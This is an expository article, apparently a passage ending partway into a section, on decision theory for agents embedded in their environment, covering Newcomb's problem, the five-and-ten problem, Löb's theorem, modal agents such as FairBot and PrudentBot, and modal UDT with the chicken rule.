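# Optimal decisions for agents inside their environment: modal agents, Garrabrant inductors and asymptotic decision theory

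## What optimal action means when the agent is part of its environment

Decision theory is the study of what an agent should do, given what it wants and believes. The usual answer is to maximise expected utility, which means taking the available action whose result would be best on average. This requires a function from actions to results. A chess program has one, since the rules fix what follows each move and the board does not depend on how the program computes. An agent that shares its world with copies of itself, or with someone who has read its source code, may not have one. Since about 2010, a small group of mathematicians and programmers, many of them at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has tried to define "the best action" for such an agent and to prove that particular agents take it.

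### The agent outside its world

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard case. At each time step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. The agent's policy π maps the history so far to a probability for each next action. The environment μ maps the history and the latest action to a probability for each next percept. The product of these factors is the probability of a whole history:

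π(a₁) · μ(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · μ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

The optimal policy for μ is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. If the agent knows μ, the problem of finding this policy is mostly solved in principle. Hutter (2003) observes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that if the environment is known and deterministic, the agent's lifetime is finite, and there are finitely many actions and percepts, then there are only finitely many behaviours, and one can examine them all.

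This works because μ has a value for every action, including those the agent never takes, so it always determines what would have happened otherwise. It also depends on the policy affecting the history only through its actions. Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines that share one tape for actions and another for percepts, while each has a private work tape. Such an environment is called a *Cartesian environment*: the agent affects it only through actions, it returns only observations and rewards, and the agent is not part of it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that this assumption is accurate for chess, Go and video games. It is also still the default. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) begins by criticizing standard reinforcement learning for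 treating a policy as separate from the world.

AIXI is Hutter's idealised agent for the case where μ is unknown. It weighs all computable environments by a prior that favours short programs, updates on its history, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture. AIXI is uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it is therefore at a higher level of incomputability than any environment it considers, so it can only model worlds that do not contain it.

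### The agent inside its world

A *non-Cartesian environment* contains the agent, and what happens in it can depend on the agent's code or on predictions of the agent, as well as on the agent's actions. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a second box is opaque. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would one-box, and left it empty otherwise.

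The programmer Vladimir Slepnev turned this story into code, in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), and again, with an idea he shared with Vladimir Nesov, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The world is a program U(), which returns the agent's utility. The agent is a subprogram A(), which returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing and has access to the source code of both programs. In a lightly rewritten form:

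```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0    # prediction
    if A() == 1:                           # choice
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

U() calls A() twice. The predictor is perfect here for the dull reason that it runs the agent. On paper there are four combinations of prediction and choice:

| Prediction | Choice | U() returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
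| 1 | 2 | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,000 |

A deterministic program without inputs gives the same answer both times, so the two middle rows never occur.

Suppose A() is a particular program that returns 2. What would U() have returned if A() had returned 1? In a Cartesian environment, we could answer this by evaluating μ at the other action, but here U() takes no argument. A() returns 2 as a matter of mathematical fact, just as 7 × 8 = 56, and U() is an expression equal to 1,000. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) makes the same point about any deterministic procedure in a deterministic world. Such a procedure can output only one action, so comparing all available actions already assumes an account of worlds in which a mathematical fact is different.

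If we compare actions by replacing A() in the text of U() with 1, running the result, and then doing the same with 2, the answer depends on which of the two calls to A() we replace. Replacing both gives 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent should one-box. Replacing only the second call, on the ground that the prediction lies in the past, compares two rows of the table with the same prediction, and two-boxing wins by 1,000 whatever that prediction was.

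Philosophers have argued over this choice for decades, in terms of probability rather than code. As Everitt and colleagues formulate the dispute, the textbook rule needs a distribution Pₐ over outcomes for each action a, and Newcomb's problem does not specify one. Let s be the content of the opaque box. Causal decision theory leaves the belief in s at P(s), because the action does not cause s. Evidential decision theory uses P(s | a), because the action is evidence about s. The causal agent therefore two-boxes and the evidential agent one-boxes. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing, so neither choice of Pₐ is the obvious reading of the problem. The theories disagree even when the predictor is imperfect, because with these payoffs the evidential agent one-boxes whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the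 time.

The crossing-out method also fails when the predictor runs a different program B(), perhaps in another programming language, that always returns what A() returns. Crossing out every A() then leaves the prediction unchanged, so the method switches from one-boxing to two-boxing, although every agent would get the same payoff as before. A commenter on Slepnev's earlier post asked what his approach, in which the agent looks for proofs about U(), adds to replacing calls with constants. Slepnev admitted that it adds little when the calls are easy to see, but said it helps when the world calls a second program that provably returns the same value. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* adds the case of an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. A search for exact copies would miss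 this opponent, even though its action clearly depends on the agent's.

A *decision problem* is a description of a world with a slot for an agent, and filling the slot fixes the outcome. Someone who writes down Newcomb's problem can compare agents by replacing A() with the program "return 1", running U(), and then doing the same with "return 2". This gives a clear sense in which one agent does better than another, but it makes the problem look easier than it is. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) warns that drawing the slot already divides the universe into an agent and everything else, and that this division is most of the difficulty. The agent isn't given that division. It has the source code of a world that already contains it, and must work out how that world depends on it.

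### The five-and-ten problem

One might blame the predictor for all of this. The five-and-ten problem has no predictor, no copies and only one call to the agent. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money:

```
def U():
    return A()    # A() returns 5 or 10
```

Suppose that A() takes the 10 and knows its own code well enough to work this out. It then considers what follows if it takes the 5. The sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5" is true, but so are "if A() = 5, then U() = 0" and "if A() = 5, then U() = 1,000,000", because ordinary logic counts an if-then statement as true whenever its first half is false. Likewise, a formal system that proves A() ≠ 5 also proves every sentence of the form "if A() = 5, then ...". In his 2011 post, Slepnev calls such sentences "silly" counterfactuals, distinguishes them from serious ones, and concedes that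 nobody can say exactly what the difference is.

The reverse case is worse. If the agent takes the 5, then "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" is vacuously true, and "if A() = 5, then U() = 5" is also true. An agent that compares these two sentences will prefer the 5, and so lose five dollars despite reasoning from true premises. It can't learn from experience that this is a mistake, because it never takes the 10 and so never sees what the 10 would have brought. Demski and Garrabrant show that a simple agent that searches for proofs about its own actions does end up in this state if it searches for long enough.

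Reading "if" as a conditional probability instead of a logical implication does not remove the problem. The agent would then compare the expected utility conditional on each action. But if it is certain to take the 5, the event A() = 10 has probability zero, and the conditional probability is zero divided by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by simply requiring that the agent's model never rule out any of its own actions, even though the policy itself is deterministic. Giving every action a positive probability makes the division possible, but it does not make the answer sensible. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action and would take the good one only if a cosmic ray hit its circuits. Conditional on the good action, then, something has damaged the agent, and it would pay a good deal to have itself reset. The good action therefore looks bad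 only because of how the agent might have come to take it.

Requiring the agent to assign high probability only to true sentences would not help. Another comment under Slepnev's 2010 post shows this with an example that carries over to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that one-boxing implies a utility of 0, and 99% sure that two-boxing implies a utility of 1,000. It two-boxes and receives 1,000. Both sentences are true, the first only because the agent did not one-box, so the agent's probabilities meet the requirement.

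The problem does not depend on self-knowledge either. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that always plays Low in a world where the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. An outside judge, asked to name the agent's best available action, starts with the outcome 3 and accepts the first action on a list that provably leads to it. The judge's answer therefore depends on the order of the list. If Med comes before High, the judge names Med, because the agent provably never plays Med and so "if Med, then 3" is provable.

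### What a theory has to supply

A theory of optimal action for agents inside their environment must define what would happen if the agent took each action (the action counterfactuals), specify a class of problems on which agents can be compared fairly, and give a guarantee about how well the recommended agent does on that class. In the Cartesian setting, where the agent is separate from its environment, the environment function μ provides the counterfactuals and the set of candidate environments is the class of problems, so only the guarantee is open to dispute.

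An *action counterfactual* states what would happen if the agent took a given action, including one it will not take. The five-and-ten problem shows that these statements must meet a stricter standard than truth. Newcomb's problem shows that "change the action and hold the rest fixed" is not a usable standard until someone specifies what to hold fixed. Causal decision theory can specify this if it starts from a causal graph in which the agent's action is a single node. Soares and Fallenstein object that nobody has explained how to get such a graph from an accurate description of the world, in which the action arises from a great many transistors.

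The class of problems matters because some problems are rigged against particular agents. For any agent, there is a program that returns 0 if the source code in the slot matches that agent's and 1,000 otherwise, so no agent is best on every decision problem. The Newcomb program above is not rigged in this way, though Newcomb's problem is sometimes said to be, because it rewards a foolish disposition. U() uses only the values that A() returns, so any agent that returns 1 gets the million, however it reached that answer. It is harder to tell whether a problem is rigged when the predictor is weaker than the agent or has to reason about the agent without running it.

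Without a guarantee, a rule for counterfactuals is only a proposal. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail problem in which the evidential rule does badly. A trading agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real, and who predicts the agent perfectly, sends a message asking for 100 million if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the message has arrived, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so the evidential agent pays. In this environment, an agent that pays loses about 100.2 million dollars on average, while one that refuses loses 0.6 million. The evidential agent applied its rule correctly, so the fault lies in using that rule for this problem.

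Optimality guarantees can vary greatly in strength. A strong one would require the agent to do at least as well as every rival on every problem in the class. Slepnev's 2011 model guarantees only that the agent takes an action if its formal system proves that action optimal, so it guarantees nothing when no such proof exists. Even for Cartesian environments, researchers disagree about what to require. Leike deliberately leaves open what counts as an optimal solution to the general reinforcement-learning problem, since a policy can earn more reward in some environments by earning less in others. One candidate he studies is asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent's value approach that of the best policy in the long run.

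## Agents that act on what they can prove

An agent that has the source code of its world can try to prove what each action would lead to. In the Newcomb program, the sentence "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" follows from the text of U() alone, so a search for proofs will eventually find it. But the five-and-ten problem suggests that the same search may also find true but useless sentences about actions the agent won't take. Whether it does depends on what a formal system can prove about a program that searches for proofs in that system. Logicians developed a theory of this well before anyone applied it to decisions.

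### The logic of provability

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express claims about what a program returns and about what PA itself proves. Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL) adds a symbol □ to propositional logic, where □φ means "φ is provable in PA". With ⊤ for truth and ⊥ for falsehood, □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, logicians have studied such systems as modal logics since the early 1970s. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with arithmetical sentences, so one can reason about PA in GL without handling the encodings.

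PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true (an assumption throughout what follows). One might therefore expect PA to prove □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ", for every sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, it does so only for sentences that it already proves:

if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ

where ⊢ stands for "proves". The version inside GL is □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis. If PA proved "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", PA would also prove the hypothesis itself, which would be very bad news if the hypothesis were false.

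Löb's theorem has a short proof from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, the statement that PA does not prove φ. That statement is equivalent to the consistency of PA plus ¬φ, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA proves φ.

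A sentence defined in terms of itself may not exist or may not be unique. For example, p ↔ ¬p has no solution, and every sentence solves p ↔ p. Neither problem arises in GL if every occurrence of p lies inside a □. A formula φ(p) with this property is *modalised* in p, and it is *fully modalised* if the same holds for all its variables. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* states that if φ(p) is modalised in p, there is a sentence H, not containing p, such that GL proves H ↔ φ(H). Any other solution is provably equivalent to H. For example, the solution of p ↔ □p is ⊤, by Löb's theorem, and the solution of p ↔ ¬□p, Gödel's "this sentence is not provable", is ¬□⊥. The theorem also holds for several equations in several unknowns.

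A small calculation gives the truth value of a solution. It evaluates the formula at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, using ordinary logic within each level, and counts □φ as true at a level if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □φ is true there. A formula without variables eventually settles on one value, which is its actual truth value. PA proves the formula if it is true at every level. For p ↔ ¬□p, the sentence p is false at level 0 and true from level 1 on, so it is true but not provable.

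### Programs that read each other's code

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the textbook strategy is to defect. Now suppose the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code before it moves.

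J. V. Howard described a program in 1988 that cooperates if and only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. It cooperates with itself and never gets a payoff of 0, but two CliqueBots that differ by a single comment in the code defect against each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if both programs do this, the simulations nest forever and neither program finishes. One could also ignore the computation and look for pairs of actions that fit both players' rules. But there are two such pairs if each player copies the other, and none if one player copies and the other does the opposite, which is the same problem as with p ↔ p and p ↔ ¬p.

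FairBot avoids all this by searching for a proof. It cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects:

[FairBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C]

Proving something about a program does not require running it, so FairBot never has to simulate an opponent that is simulating FairBot. In FairBot's formula, the opponent's action occurs only inside a box. When two such programs meet, their definitions form a system of equations with every unknown inside a box, and by the fixed-point theorem this system has exactly one solution. FairBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because that would require PA to prove something false.

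FairBot cooperates with itself, as Slepnev first proved. This is less obvious, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Each program needs a proof about the other before it cooperates, so one might expect neither to find one and both to defect. The explanation doesn't depend on the two programs being identical, so take two separately written FairBots. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

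1. By the two programs' definitions, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. So PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of each half, and PA can verify this, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Both programs therefore find the proofs they are looking for. The argument doesn't depend on comparing their source code, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as those systems share a core that can carry out the steps above. The programs cooperate rather than defect because FairBot acts on a proof of cooperation and defects by default. By the same argument, a program that defects when it can prove its opponent defects, and cooperates by default, will defect against its own copy.

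FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, although defecting would have earned 3 instead of 2. PrudentBot corrects this with a second condition. It cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. As a formula:

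[PrudentBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(PrudentBot) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DefectBot) = D])

The extra axiom looks like a technicality, but PrudentBot needs it. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that there is no such proof, since proving that anything at all is unprovable amounts to proving PA consistent. PA+1 can. The level calculation shows what happens with and without the axiom:

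| Match (action of the program named first) | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D |
| PrudentBot without the extra axiom, against itself | C | D | D |

The last column gives the action actually taken. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against CooperateBot for a payoff of 3. Without the axiom, PrudentBot no longer cooperates with itself.

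Barasz and colleagues argue that an agent need not repay CooperateBot's apparent trust, because many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without trusting anyone. A cold virus, for example, does not mutate into something that would put its host in hospital, but the host has no obligation to infect friends in return.

FairBot and PrudentBot are both *modal agents*. A modal agent X has a fully modalised formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, such that PA proves for every opponent Z

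[X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C])

PrudentBot's list contains DefectBot, while FairBot's is empty. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because a modal agent treats any two opponents with provably identical behaviour alike, even if their code differs. The lists are needed because a modal agent X with an empty list cannot both provably cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA then proves that both FairBot and CooperateBot cooperate with X, and X has no other way to tell them apart.

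### Opponents with other interests

PrudentBot does very well against this small field, which raises the question of whether it is the best modal agent. No program can be best against unrestricted opponents, because an opponent, like a world program, can check for one agent's source code and punish only that agent. Modal agents cannot inspect code in this way, so Barasz and colleagues asked whether some notion of optimality might hold among them, and found several obstacles.

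One obstacle to defining optimality for modal agents is that an opponent can reward or punish an agent for its behaviour in some other match. TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. Cooperating with DefectBot is a mistake, but because CooperateBot does so, it gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 1. More generally, for any two modal agents that behave differently against some modal agent, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. No modal agent can therefore do at least as well as every rival against every opponent, so any useful notion of optimality has to excuse losses of this sort.

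Another obstacle is that modal opponents cannot expose every weakness. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two always act alike, and no modal agent can exploit JustBot. A program that compares source code can exploit it by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against everyone else. JustBot then cooperates and gets 0. Under a criterion that considers only modal opponents, JustBot still ranks as highly as FairBot.

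Modal agents also have limited foresight. Barasz and colleagues define a family of opponents, WaitFairBot_K, that defect at every level of the level calculation up to K, exactly like DefectBot, and can cooperate only at higher levels. If an agent's formula has settled on defecting against DefectBot by level K, the agent also defects against WaitFairBot_K, which then defects too. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot therefore misses out on mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough, while CooperateBot achieves it. For FairBot, K = 0 is enough, because WaitFairBot_0's cooperation would imply that PA is consistent, so PA can't prove that it cooperates.

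Barasz and colleagues point out that none of this rules out a sensible criterion of optimality. They think PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents one would expect to meet, since nothing like TrollBot or JustBot should arise naturally, but they leave open how to make that reasoning precise.

### Proof searches of limited length

FairBot cannot run on an actual computer. To defect, it has to establish that no proof of any length shows that its opponent cooperates, which in general requires a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that answers whether any given program halts. A real program has to stop searching at some point, so Critch's FairBot_k checks only proofs that fit into k characters and defects if it finds none. This seems to bring back the objection that two such programs will wait for each other in vain, except that now they run out of time and defect. Critch asked dozens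 of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none initially gave both the right answer and a valid argument for it.

For large k, FairBot_k cooperates with itself. The ordinary Löb's theorem does not show this, because it places no limit on the length of proofs. Critch proves a version that does. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. If the system proves

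for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

then there is a threshold k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for all k > k̂. The bound f(k) must grow fast enough. A proof about a particular k needs about log k characters just to write k down, and some more to turn a proof into a proof that the first proof exists. Critch expects this overhead to be roughly proportional to the length of the proof in practical systems, so any bound that grows faster than log k would do.

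Let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, so the condition holds with f(k) = k. The two programs therefore cooperate for every k above the threshold. The search succeeds because the length of the required proof grows roughly with log k, which is far below the search limit of k characters for large k.

Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different search limits. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other cooperates, and must allow longer proofs when the opponent's code is long. All such pairs cooperate once both limits are large enough. Ordinary computable programs can therefore cooperate through Löb's theorem, though this result doesn't reduce the computation their proof searches need.

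### From an opponent to a world

A single agent in a world that contains it can use the same method. Instead of asking whether its opponent cooperates, it asks whether an action leads to a good outcome. Slepnev worked this out under his forum name, cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. In the simplest case the agent either acts or does not, and there is one good outcome, o. The agent acts if it can prove that acting implies the good outcome, so its action a solves a ↔ □(a → o). What it does depends on how o depends on a:

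| The good outcome occurs | Solution for a | Does the agent act? | Good outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always (o = ⊤) | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| never (o = ⊥) | □⊥ | no | no |
| if the agent acts (o = a) | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| if the agent does not act (o = ¬a) | □⊥ | no | yes |

The agent gets the good outcome whenever that is possible, even though a and o are both fixed sentences of arithmetic, with no variable for the action. The outcome depends on the action only through what PA can prove about a and o.

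In a comment under the post, Benja Fallenstein sketched the general definitions. In their fuller form, a *modal decision problem* with m actions and n outcomes is a sequence of formulas P₁(a₁, …, aₘ), …, Pₙ(a₁, …, aₘ), where aᵢ stands for "the agent takes action i", Pⱼ stands for "outcome j occurs", and GL proves that exactly one of the Pⱼ holds. For Newcomb's problem, let a mean "the agent one-boxes". In each formula below, the first half describes the prediction and the second half the choice:

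| Outcome | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1,001,000 | a ∧ ¬a |
| 1,000,000 | a ∧ a |
| 1,000 | ¬a ∧ ¬a |
| 0 | ¬a ∧ a |

The top and bottom formulas are contradictions, which is how the logic excludes the outcomes where the prediction is wrong.

A *modal decision theory* is a sequence of formulas T₁(u₁, …, uₙ), …, Tₘ(u₁, …, uₙ), where uⱼ stands for "outcome j occurs" and Tᵢ for "take action i". Again, it must be provable that exactly one formula holds, but now every formula must also be fully modalised. The world program can run the agent, so the decision problem can refer to actions outside boxes. The agent can't run the world program, because that would run the agent again and the computation would never end. Its action can therefore depend only on what is provable about the world.

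Every decision theory gives a definite result on every decision problem with matching numbers of actions and outcomes. Substitute the problem's formulas for the variables uⱼ in the theory. All the uⱼ were inside boxes, so all the aᵢ are now inside boxes too. By the fixed-point theorem there are sentences A₁, …, Aₘ such that GL proves

Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P₁(A₁, …, Aₘ), …, Pₙ(A₁, …, Aₘ))

for each i, and any other solution is provably equivalent to this one. Exactly one of the Aᵢ is true, and it gives the agent's action. Putting the Aᵢ back into the problem's formulas gives the outcome, which is unique for the same reason. *From halting oracles to modal logic* describes how to obtain such formulas from an agent written as a program with a halting oracle: list every possible combination of answers the oracle could give about provability, and work out which action follows from each. Since the fixed points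 can be computed, an ordinary program can predict what the oracle-using agent does in any world written this way.

*Modal UDT* is the decision theory that searches for the best outcome it can prove an action leads to. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, a family of proposals in which the agent evaluates the output of its decision algorithm, wherever in the world that algorithm runs. As a program:

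```
def A():
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = o":
                return a
    return the first action
```

On the Newcomb program, with one-boxing (1) tried before two-boxing (2), the search goes as follows.

1. The best outcome on the list is 1,001,000. Suppose PA proved "A() = 1 → U() = 1,001,000". It also proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" from the text of U(), so it would prove A() ≠ 1. But the agent would already have found the first proof and returned 1, which would make A() ≠ 1 false. PA is sound, so there is no such proof.
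2. Suppose PA proved "A() = 2 → U() = 1,001,000". It also proves "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000", so it would prove A() ≠ 2. By step 1 the agent has not yet returned anything, so it would return 2 here, and again PA would have proved something false.
3. The next outcome is 1,000,000. PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000", so the agent returns 1.

The agent one-boxes and gets the million. It doesn't need to find the places in U() where its own code runs, so step 3 also works with the rewritten predictor B(), for which the crossing-out method fails.

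### Spurious proofs

A proof of "A() = a → U() = o" is *spurious* if it works only because PA proves A() ≠ a, so that the implication would hold for any outcome. Steps 1 and 2 above are needed because an agent that searches less carefully can find such proofs and act on them.

In the five-and-ten problem, U() returns whatever A() returns. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y". It takes the 5 if it finds one with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the 10. Let s be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". If s is provable, the agent finds a suitable proof and takes the 5. Then U() is 5, so the first half of s is true, and A() is not 10, so the second half is vacuously true. This argument needs only the code of A() and U(), so PA can carry it out and proves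 □s → s. By Löb's theorem, PA proves s. The agent finds the proof, concludes that the 10 is worth nothing, and takes the 5.

PA has proved nothing false, since the agent's choice makes s true. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* observes that the agent's first rule is equivalent to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. Two FairBots cooperate by the same reasoning, but here it does harm because the rule accepts any favourable comparison, however the proof was obtained.

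As a natural repair, a commenter under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested that the agent ignore an implication when it is easier to prove that its "if" part is false. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer. Whether the agent acts correctly would then depend on details of how the system lists its proofs, and nobody knew how to reason about those in general. An earlier version of his agent limited the length of the proofs it considered. This works if the limit is right, but nothing in the world program determines that limit.

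Modal UDT doesn't need such a test. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with the outcome 10 and looks for an action that provably leads to it. Suppose it considers taking the 5 first. PA proves "A() = 5 → U() = 5", so if PA also proved "A() = 5 → U() = 10", it would prove A() ≠ 5. But the agent would take the 5 on finding that second proof, and PA would have proved something false. So there is no such proof. The agent then considers taking the 10, finds a proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 10", which follows from the code, and takes the 10.

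The argument is general. Suppose PA proves that the agent won't take some action a. Then it also proves that taking a leads to every outcome on the list, including the best, so the search stops at the best outcome, either at a or at an earlier action. Since PA is sound, the agent won't take a, so the search must stop at an earlier action, and that action really does lead to the best outcome. If PA excludes no action, there are no spurious proofs to find. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent always gets the best outcome that PA proves it can attain.

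Spurious proofs can still exist, although cousin_it first claimed otherwise. Fallenstein pointed out that if the agent tries the 10 first, PA can prove that it will take the 10, and can then prove anything about taking the 5. These proofs do no harm, because the agent has already secured the best outcome. The argument also depends on the searcher and the agent being the same program. If a judge uses the search to assess a different agent, the judge's choice does not affect that agent's action, so the contradiction disappears.

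### The chicken rule

Slepnev's 2011 agent deals with spurious proofs more directly. It has a halting oracle and a formal system S, such as PA, and follows three steps:

1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a a value u such that S proves "A() = a → U() = u". If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest value.

The agent first applies the *chicken rule*, under which it takes any action it can prove it won't take. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe. A comment under the post traces the rule to that April, in the wording "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The rule applies however good or bad the action is, but an agent using a sound proof system never invokes it. A proof of A() ≠ a would lead the agent to do a, making the proved statement false.

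In the five-and-ten problem, S proves from the code that taking the 10 yields 10. If S also proved that taking the 10 yields 0, it would prove that the agent does not take the 10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, so there is no such proof. The agent therefore compares 5 with 10 and takes the 10. S cannot prove which action the agent takes, although the program is deterministic.

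S must be sound here, not just consistent. Slepnev first wrote that a proof of A() ≠ a would make S inconsistent, and corrected this to "unsound" after a reader objected. Suppose the agent checks action 1 before action 2, and S proves only A() ≠ 2. The agent then returns 2, so S has proved something false. But S may still be consistent, because it cannot prove that it has no proof of A() ≠ 1, and with such a proof the agent would have returned 1. If S had a false axiom of this kind, the chicken rule could make the agent take a terrible action because the axiom implies that it won't.

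Some form of the rule seems unavoidable because of Löb's theorem. Suppose an agent never takes action a when it can prove that it won't, and PA can verify this from the agent's code. Then PA proves □(A() ≠ a) → A() ≠ a, and by Löb's theorem it proves A() ≠ a. The agent therefore never takes a, even if a would be by far the best choice. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen derived a result of this kind for agents that search for proofs in a simple order that they know. In the abstract published in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014), he concludes that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour for this class of agents.

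Modal UDT has no chicken step, but its search has the same effect. Abram Demski noted in a comment under Slepnev's post on modal fixed points that if the agent provably won't take an action, that action also provably leads to the best outcome, so the search favors it. The 2011 agent needed an explicit rule because it looked for only one value per action and might have accepted a spurious one. A comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that the optimality theorem for modal UDT should hold for both designs. For agents that use probabilities, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an analogous fix, occasional random exploration, which keeps every action's probability above zero.

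The two agents differ when proofs are missing. If S proves no value for one action, the 2011 agent gives up, even if another action is provably excellent. A reader suggested counting the unproven action as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would run, but he was uncomfortable calling the agent optimal in worlds with such actions, which often come from games whose players are in different positions. Modal UDT does not need a value for every action. It takes the action with the best outcome it can prove, or its default action if it finds no proof, so it can miss a better action whose outcome PA cannot determine. Soares and Fallenstein expect this to happen in worlds with randomness and in worlds where other agents search for proofs about what the UDT agent will do.

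## When modal agents are optimal, and when none can be

Modal UDT gets the best outcome that PA proves it can attain, but a much simpler agent may do better. A more demanding standard is to compare the agent with every other agent that could take its place in the problem. This comparison is fair only if two agents get the same outcome whenever they act alike, a condition that Benja Fallenstein expressed as a formula of GL.

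### Problems that depend only on the action

Take two agents with m available actions. Let aᵢ mean that the first agent takes action i, and bᵢ that the second does. Write a ↔ b for "aᵢ ↔ bᵢ for every i", and P(a) ↔ P(b) for the same statement about the outcomes of a decision problem P. The problem is *provably extensional* if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

In words, equal actions give equal outcomes. The formulas for Newcomb's problem in the last section meet this condition because the agent's action appears in them only outside boxes, which makes the condition a tautology of propositional logic. A problem of this kind may still contain boxes around other sentences.

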